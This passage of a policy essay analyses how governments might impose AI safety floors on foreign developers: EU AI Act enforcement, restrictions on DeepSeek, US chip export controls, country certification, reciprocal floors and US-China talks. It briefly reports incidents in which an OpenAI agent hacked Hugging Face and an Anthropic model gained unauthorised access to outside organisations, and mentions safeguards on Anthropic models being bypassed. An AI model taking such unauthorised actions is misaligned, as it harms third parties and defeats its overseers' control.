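When a country without a frontier developer copies a rule, the duties apply in a larger market, which can make a company more willing to follow them everywhere. In the earlier example, selling only the compliant version cost a developer $30 million a year in lost profit outside Europe. If running two versions costs $20 million, the developer keeps both.

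Now suppose that countries with a share m of its business outside Europe copy the European rule. The developer must sell the compliant version there anyway, so extending it to the remaining countries costs only 30 × (1 − m) million dollars. One version becomes the better choice when

30 × (1 − m) ≤ 20

which is true once m reaches one third.

Copying also makes leaving more expensive. In the earlier example, a developer that earned only $60 million in Europe was better off leaving. If countries worth another $200 million adopted the same rule, the developer would have to give up $260 million to avoid $40 million in compliance costs and $30 million in lost profit elsewhere. Both calculations assume that one version satisfies every country's rule, which becomes less likely as governments add their own requirements.

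The effect is limited to duties that are costly to confine to one region. Even if all twenty jurisdictions adopted the EU's duties, American and Chinese developers could still release new models at home first, so they would still fear being overtaken by a rival from the other country.

Countries with no frontier developer have less reason to worry about slowing one down. Schwab and colleagues note that some of the most demanding bills are in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary measures. They suggest that rules may become less ambitious as the local industry grows, but their sample is not enough to establish this. If so, strict copies of a rule will mostly appear in countries where they do least to restrain the main rivals.

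Some of these countries could still matter because developers might move there. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions on general-purpose AI, but the only binding ones come from data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone. If a Gulf government required developers to test models trained on its territory, it could discourage companies from moving there to avoid American or European rules. It would also give up one way to attract them.

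A country that cannot punish a foreign developer can also pass information to a government that can. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries could keep their own databases of serious incidents and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the European market. The AI Office could then act on a Kenyan report about an American model. But ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting requirement of their own for serious incidents, and Kenya has not yet set up the reporting channel it promised.

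## Conditions on access to markets, chips and models

A government can also restrain foreign developers by withholding something they need. It can set market-access conditions, which a foreign developer must meet before selling in the country, and it can provide advanced chips or models only to customers who accept certain terms.

A condition on access gives a developer a reason to change only if the developer can meet it. A company that can regain access by testing its models may decide the tests are worth the trouble, but more safety work won't help a company that a government has shut out for being Chinese. Most measures against Chinese developers so far have had little to do with how safe their models are.

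### European enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it in the EU, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million even if it earned very little in Europe. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

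The Commission usually begins by asking questions. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require a provider to produce documents showing that it complies. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The same article reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it.

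The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Some concerned safety, including how providers secure their models, whether independent experts evaluate them and how providers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission did not name them. A request does not mean a company has broken the law.

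In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests from the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests followed incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent hacked the platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

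Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The main difficulty is probably that both happened during tests, and the Act excludes most testing before a model reaches the market. If the experts who doubt that the Act applies are right, the Commission can ask about the safety of released models but has less power over the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

Virkkunen linked enforcement to global competition, which she called tough. She said some companies were under pressure and there was a clear danger that they would release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch. European law can counter this pressure because these companies want to sell in Europe. The Commission has also shown it will penalise large American companies. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed how it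 displays its search results, according to etailment.

An order under the AI Act can remove a model only from the EU. An American developer that lost access to Europe would lose revenue, but it could keep training and using its models at home, so it would lose little time to its rivals. If the Commission repeatedly withdrew the best American models, European businesses would have to work with weaker ones, so it will probably use this power rarely.

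### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and several governments restricted it within weeks. The table gives the main examples.

| Who acted | What they did | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
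| South Korea's privacy regulator, February 2025 | Advised DeepSeek to suspend new downloads | Data protection | DeepSeek changed its privacy practices, and downloads resumed in April |
| Taiwan and Australia, early 2025 | Banned DeepSeek from government devices | National security | Officials lost access, but the public did not |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner, June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Transfer of personal data to China | The two companies had to decide whether to remove it |
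| Italy's competition authority, June 2025 | Investigated whether DeepSeek warned users about false answers | Consumer protection | The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings |

None of these authorities asked whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The data protection cases concerned the app and the Chinese servers behind it. A European company can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own machines, which removes the regulators' objection because no data goes to China, but doesn't make the model any safer.

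DeepSeek did respond to authorities that gave it a way back into the market. In South Korea it took about ten weeks to satisfy the regulator. In Italy it had told the data protection authority that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it, but it later made commitments to the competition authority. However, a new privacy policy and a clearer warning took little effort, so these cases are weak evidence that a Chinese developer would accept months of testing to keep its European users, especially since it earns little from them.

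The bans on government devices put even less pressure on DeepSeek, because officials in Canberra or Taipei are a tiny share of its users and there is no safety standard it could meet to have the bans lifted. Governments could instead buy only models that had passed tests by a body such as UK AISI or CAISI, which already test Chinese models, and apply the same rule to American suppliers. This would affect developers that want government contracts, but those that give their models away would have little reason to care.

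### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a more ambitious market-access condition, under which countries would need certification. They restrict it to civilian AI and have frontier models mainly in mind. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization.
2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to the developers based there.
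3. The organisation checks whether the country's oversight meets the standards and, if it does, certifies the country. It does not certify companies.
4. Member countries pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After some lead time, a country may need to have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified.

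The last step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions. Enforcing them is costly, so each government would prefer to leave it to others. Under this proposal, a government that stopped enforcing would lose its own certification and its access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues point out that members would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing sanctions, whereas normally they have to coordinate to enforce them.

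The import rule also threatens much more trade than a ban on foreign AI services would. Suppose an uncertified country sells members $2 billion of AI services and $300 billion of goods a year, and its AI is used in making a third of those goods. A ban on the services would put $2 billion of annual trade at risk, while the proposal would put $102 billion at risk. Even a developer with no foreign customers would then face pressure from carmakers and electronics companies in its own country that export.

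This strength is also the proposal's main practical weakness. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether an uncertified model wrote part of its software, and the carmaker may not know either. Members would probably have to rely on declarations, supplier audits and whistleblowers. Members would also lose $100 billion of goods that their own people want to buy, which makes the threat less believable. A narrower rule covering AI services and products that run an AI model would be easier to enforce, but it would threaten less trade.

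Certifying countries helps governments that guard their developers' secrets, because national regulators deal with the companies and no international inspector needs to see a model's weights. Countries without much regulatory capacity could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. They leave out military AI because they expect agreement on it to take longer, so a government could be certified and still race to develop AI in its own military laboratories.

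### What aviation, shipping and finance show

The proposal borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. All three set standards that national authorities apply, and other countries do much of the enforcement.

Aviation provides the closest precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from that country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own names. These restrictions apply to all of the country's airlines, however careful, because the FAA assesses the regulator.

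The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines couldn't expand in their most important foreign market, and the Mexican legislature changed the country's aviation law. The FAA gave technical help and restored the top rating in September 2023. India recovered its rating in about 14 months, from January 2014 to April 2015. Thailand took more than nine years.

These cases suggest that limiting market access can improve a foreign regulator, though governments probably also acted to protect their own citizens from plane crashes. The process may be too slow for AI, however. Mexico took 28 months, while most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. A foreign developer could go through several generations of models while its government worked towards certification.

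An AI developer might avoid the scheme by setting up its headquarters in the most lenient certified country, much as a shipowner can register a ship in a country with undemanding inspectors without moving the business there. To counter this in shipping, port inspectors may board foreign ships, whatever flag they fly, and detain the dangerous ones. The main safety conventions also bar members from treating ships from non-member countries more favourably than their own. The equivalent for AI would be to test each foreign model before it goes on sale, as the Commission now can. Such tests may show what a model can do, but they reveal less about how carefully the developer trained it or what the developer uses internally.

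The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It cannot punish them, but banks elsewhere check transactions with those countries more closely, which makes business with them slower and more expensive. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder "grey" list reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Many countries reform to get off that list. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the harsher list for years because their governments are already largely cut off from foreign finance and put other aims first. A certification scheme for AI would have similarly little influence on a government that saw the AI race as a matter of survival.

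### American chip controls

The United States also limits who can get the hardware for a frontier model, and has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Their original purpose, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was to stop certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. The controls depend on the chip, the buyer and the destination, so a Chinese developer cannot earn an exemption by making its models safer.

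The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, came closer to a set of conditions. It required a licence for exporting advanced chips to anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. Arms-embargoed countries such as China remained mostly excluded. Data-centre operators outside the embargoed countries could apply for an approved status that let them install more chips. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) promised access to those who would "abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The detailed conditions published by BIS required an approved operator, among other things, to

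- store the most advanced model weights on dedicated devices, and add protection to any connection through which someone could extract them within six months
- have an accredited outside assessor confirm its security every year
- report twice a year where its chips were
- vet anyone with unescorted access to the data centre
- make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance
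- ask permission before training the most advanced models outside allied countries.

Some of these duties, particularly those on security and outside assessment, would fit easily into a safety floor. They would have bound companies abroad that American law could otherwise hardly reach, and BIS could have punished violations simply by withdrawing its approval and refusing more chips. But the conditions were designed to protect chips and models from thieves and hostile governments. They did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, and they explicitly allowed operators to publish model weights on purpose.

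The rule also controlled exports of model weights that developers kept private and had trained with at least 10^26 operations. This control extended to some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A safety duty based on the use of such chips could likewise apply to a laboratory that sold nothing in the United States.

Nobody knows how well any of this would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

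### Rented chips

The rule that replaced it concerns rented computing power. After the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

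Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other listed countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at that speed, which real training doesn't reach, 750 of them would need about ten months to match the largest Chinese training run known by October 2026, and more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could use several unconnected data centres, each under the limit, but training one large model across them would be difficult.

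A licence is also needed if someone else uses the rented chips to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The US government has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. This warning is partly aimed at governments, as in the proposal by Trager and colleagues.

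A legal challenge may overturn at least part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate such services. The bill has not passed.

If the rule works, it should widen the American lead, which would make a domestic floor less risky for American developers. The rule gives Chinese developers no reason to be more careful, and it might make them less careful, since a company short of chips has fewer to spare for safety tests.

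### Tying chips to safety

Some proposals would make access to chips depend on safety. Trager and colleagues would let countries certified as meeting safety standards buy chips freely. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to prevent outsiders from undercutting them.

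The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. That history is a warning as well as a model, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation, and India went on to build its own reactors. A supplier can refuse further deliveries but cannot easily take back what it has already delivered. The same is true of AI chips, but they become outdated much faster than reactors, so a developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying them.

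The two uses of chip controls also conflict. Amodei's plan for a longer American lead depends on keeping advanced chips from China, so Washington would have to give up some of that lead to reward safe Chinese developers with chips. It would also need to check that the chips did not go to less careful laboratories or the Chinese military. An American government that mainly feared falling behind would probably refuse such an exchange, and a Chinese government would have little reason to accept safety conditions without one.

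### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

The United States has also briefly controlled access to finished models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June 2026. It made Fable widely available but limited access to the more capable Mythos because of its hacking ability, according to *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast.

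On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model anywhere in the world. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic had no reliable way to screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

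Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

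The reason for the order is still in dispute. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a narrow technique that had identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

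The legal basis was unusual too. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the government treated online access to a model as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. The government also relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify a restriction on foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order came by private letter, so outsiders could not comment on it first, and Hoefer worries that a series of such decisions could in effect become an unwritten rule.

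The order made a model's availability depend on its safeguards, and access returned once officials were satisfied with them. It did not restrain any foreign developer, but it held back one of the leading American developers for up to 18 days. Anthropic objected that the same standard would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. It still supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that the process is set out in law, open and based on technical facts.

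The order may also have encouraged leakage. Foreign companies that had built products on Fable learned that Washington could switch the model off without notice, which it cannot do to a downloaded Chinese model. No one has measured how many customers switched to other models, and the effect of such a short stoppage was probably small. But repeated orders would give foreign governments and businesses a good reason to avoid American models.

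### Developers that can do without access

Market-access conditions have little effect on a developer that sells nothing in the market, or that has a government or wealthy investor willing to pay its costs. A European ban on its chatbot would not slow down a Chinese laboratory working for the state. A chip shortage might affect it, so supply conditions can reach some developers that market conditions cannot.

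Open-weight models weaken both kinds of condition, because no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones, presumably because controlling a model achieves little when anyone can download one at least as good for free. As open models improve, a rule like this covers fewer closed ones.

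If a country required local cloud companies to host only models that had passed certain tests, the rule would stop most businesses from using an unsafe foreign model, because those businesses need large, reliable computers. It would do much less to stop a criminal who rents a few machines abroad.

### Trade law

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members from treating similar imports differently because of where they come from, or from treating them worse than domestic products. A government can justify an exception, for instance to protect human life, but it must apply the exception without arbitrary discrimination. How far these rules cover AI models is unsettled. A model that people use over the internet is probably a service, and countries have made different commitments on services. A ban on physical goods made with uncertified AI would come under the stricter rules on goods.

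A trade dispute over shrimp shows what even-handed treatment might require. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had refused shrimp from boats that used the right equipment because their country lacked a certificate. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept programmes that were comparable in effect and made an effort to negotiate.

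Trager and colleagues include an appendix on trade law, and their scheme resembles the American one in that it certifies countries. A careful developer in an uncertified country could make the same complaint as the careful shrimp boat operators. The scheme would be legally safer if it accepted different but equally effective national methods, was open to any country, and let individual developers from uncertified countries prove that their models were safe. But certifying countries is meant to put pressure on their governments, and the last change would reduce that pressure.

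The EU's AI Act is easier to defend under WTO rules because it sets the same duties for European and foreign providers. Bans on using DeepSeek on government devices are also easier to defend, because a separate agreement governs public procurement and China had not joined it when the bans began. Rules that single out Chinese companies usually have to rely on the national security exception. The United States maintains that each country may decide for itself when that exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed.

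In practice, trade law may not restrain countries much. China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. But the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

### Retaliation and substitutes

A country that cannot win in court can retaliate. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, many of which are Chinese. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended these measures for a year. China therefore got an American export rule suspended within weeks by threatening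 to withhold materials American companies needed. A safety condition on chips could meet the same response, and China's draft export rules of October 2026 would give it more ways to apply pressure.

Smaller countries have fewer ways to retaliate, but they can choose other suppliers. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent company. A data-centre company in Brazil that must wait for a US licence has more reason to consider Chinese chips, if China has enough to export.

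China is also developing its own substitutes for American chips. Huawei sells AI chips there as an alternative to Nvidia's, and each American restriction gives Chinese developers another reason to buy them. A shortage of advanced chips still holds these developers back, so access to American ones is valuable to them. As China makes more of its own, it would accept fewer safety commitments in exchange for that access.

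## Floors that depend on what other countries do

Withholding a market or a chip puts pressure on other countries. A government can also attach the condition to its own rule. A reciprocal floor is a floor whose strictness depends on what other countries or rivals do, and it can take three forms:

- A start condition delays a duty until other countries adopt a similar one.
- A lapse clause suspends a duty if a foreign rival gets too close.
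- Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's safety tests in place of its own.

### What a condition changes

In the earlier example, a home company that obeys a floor alone gets 0 and its foreign rival gets 4. Each gets 3 if both keep up safety work, and 1 if neither does. Suppose each government cares only about its own company's payoff. If the home floor applies whatever the foreign country does, the foreign government does better by refusing to adopt one, because its company gets 4 instead of 3. If the home floor applies only while the foreign country has one too, the foreign government does better by agreeing, because both companies get 3 instead of 1.

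This works only if the home government can tell whether the foreign floor is real. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, and the foreign government announces a floor but doesn't enforce it. Its company gets 4 a year until the home government finds out and drops its own floor, and 1 a year after that. Over ten years the company gets 30 if the foreign floor is enforced, and 3n + 10 if the cheating stays hidden for n years. The company therefore gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than six years and eight months. If the race lasts only three years, the cheating has to stay hidden for just over two.

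Detection also reduces how much the home government needs to trust the rival. Let h be the probability that the rival is honest. Ten years without any floor are worth 10 to the home company. If cheating would never be detected, joining is worth 30h, so it is the better choice only if h exceeds one third. If cheating would be detected after two years, joining is worth 30h + 8(1 − h), and h need only exceed one eleventh.

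These figures are based on the assumption that falling behind is a mild setback, but some governments see it very differently. In November, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. A president who believes this would want much more than a one-in-eleven chance that the other side was honest.

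### Waiting for others to go first

To apply a start condition, governments have to determine whether other countries have adopted the duty and whether they enforce it. Adoption is easy to check because statutes are public, but enforcement is open to dispute. For example, South Korea's AI Basic Act began with a promise of no fines for at least a year, and another country could reasonably have argued that this did or did not satisfy its own start condition.

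The EU's climate policy shows the risk of vague triggers. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the higher target, partly because governments could always disagree about which efforts were comparable.

A numerical trigger is clearer. The Paris climate agreement took effect once at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. An AI agreement could use shares of computing power in the same way. By the estimates Gomes cites, a trigger above 85% would require China to join, and one above about 25% would require the United States. Nobody has an exact count, so countries could dispute whether a trigger close to either figure had been met.

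An agreement that every important country has to join can be blocked by any one of them. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later the United States and China still have not. The treaty has probably had some effect anyway, as no country except North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998.

Governments can also end up waiting for each other even when no formal condition requires it. The EU twice postponed stricter capital rules for banks' trading, from 2025 to 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version. European banks had argued that going first would put them at a disadvantage. If a frontier safety floor had a start condition, developers could cite that condition to make the same argument.

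### Lapsing when a rival gets close

A lapse clause answers the objection that a floor could make the home country lose its lead, but someone has to measure that lead, and measurements vary widely. If an American floor lapsed whenever a Chinese model came within six months of the best American one, CAISI's overall estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind would have kept the floor in force. The floor would have lapsed under the two-month gap found on DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks.

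Domestic developers and their foreign rivals would both have reasons to mislead whoever did the measuring. A domestic developer that disliked the floor would point to the tests on which Chinese models did best. A Chinese laboratory that wanted its American competitors to remain bound by the floor could keep its strongest model private. A domestic developer could also delay costly compliance work, hoping the clause would soon take effect. Naming one tester and one method in the law would reduce these problems, but laboratories could still keep models private.

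A lapse clause may also remove the legal minimum at the worst time, since a close competitor could make frontrunners less careful. A milder version could shorten waiting periods when the lead shrinks but keep the duties that take little time, such as incident reporting and security for model weights.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic has made a company-level promise that resembles a lapse clause. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities, regardless of what competitors did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced this commitment with a promise to hold back only if Anthropic has a significant lead.

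The case for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace. It also loses access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and probably some of its influence over policy. Honesty is another argument for the change, since governments might have relied on a pledge that the company would have abandoned under pressure. The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is useful to legislators because it is roughly what a floor would have to add.

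Critics say Anthropic dropped the pledge as it was becoming harder to keep, which is what the theory of races predicts for voluntary commitments. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer adopted the same policy, it could bind at most one of them, because only one company can be well ahead of all the others, and it would bind none of them in a close race.

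Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so an American floor would bind them too. Even if no foreign government joined, the floor could cause a slowdown that Anthropic no longer promises to make alone.

Californian law did not prevent the change because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in the framework it published to comply with SB 53. The company can lawfully weaken even that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

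### Proposals to slow down together

If developers slowed down together, none would have to pause alone. In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* proposed a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps. The first includes placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and the last is coordination with authoritarian governments.

In this plan, China matters mainly because it limits how long American developers can slow down. If they had a six-month lead and kept one month in reserve, they could delay for a total of five months. If they delayed one dangerous model by four months, they would have one month left for the next, unless their lead had grown in the meantime.

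The plan gives Beijing little reason to help. China would remain short of chips during the first two steps and would then be invited to coordinate while still behind. A government in that position might prefer to wait until its developers had caught up. Chinese state media had already attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan makes a similar point about American policy as a whole, saying that Washington wants both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage.

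China's leaders have been more conciliatory in public. In September Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", as paraphrased in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. He also called for joint work against misuse, but did not offer to slow down.

Washington's public position left even less room for a joint slowdown. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November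 VOA reported that Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These objections are mostly to international control, so they would not rule out two national floors, each enforced by its own government.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have been talking about AI since the spring, and Beijing confirmed in May that they would hold a formal dialogue on governing it (South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If China believes him, it may expect to get better terms by catching up first.

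China also has reasons to talk now. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of China specialists, describes Beijing's worry that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remain exposed. This makes an agreement on misuse and crisis communication attractive to Beijing. But it also predicts that Beijing will speed up its own work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to overtake the United States.

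In September, China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At the dialogue, Bessent proposed an alert system for serious incidents and kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

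The announcement did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might or might not have qualified, since it hit a private company and both companies were based in the United States.

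A government can report only the safety incidents it knows about. American developers have no general federal duty to report them, and California's reports go to a state agency. A federal floor that required reporting would therefore make a channel for sharing incident reports with China more useful, whether or not China passed the same law.

In his fullest account of the dialogue, on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff report, notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

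Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but apparently did not specify any.

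None of this binds a developer. The dialogue commits officials to meet, the channel carries messages between governments, and the military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI. The November rule on rented chips binds companies but has no safety conditions.

Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Keeping the two subjects apart probably made agreement easier, but it also means the talks do not yet address the pressure on companies to cut safety work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

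### Accepting each other's tests

The planned exchange on testing could eventually lead to mutual recognition, which drug regulators already use. Since 2019, American and EU authorities have relied on each other's inspections of drug factories, after the Americans had assessed each member state's inspectorate. Each side still decides for itself which drugs to approve. Governments could similarly share results from tests for dangerous capabilities and still make their own decisions about releases.

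They would have to be able to see how the tests work, whether the testers are independent, and whether the tested model is the one on sale. The last is harder to check for AI than for drugs, because a developer can alter a model in an afternoon after it has been tested.

When countries accept each other's safety tests, one regulator's mistakes can also spread to the others. Most aviation regulators accepted the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review. With AI, a developer might also seek out the most lenient recognised tester, and a government with weak tests would gain access to foreign markets for its developers without improving those tests.

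Neither the United States nor China currently requires much safety testing that the other could recognise. American law requires no federal test before release, and China's mandatory tests mostly concern political content. Sharing the most sensitive tests would also be risky, because questions about weapons reveal which knowledge is dangerous and developers could train their models on the answers. Recognition between allies is more realistic, and British and American testers have already assessed Kimi K3 together. The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies certify high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

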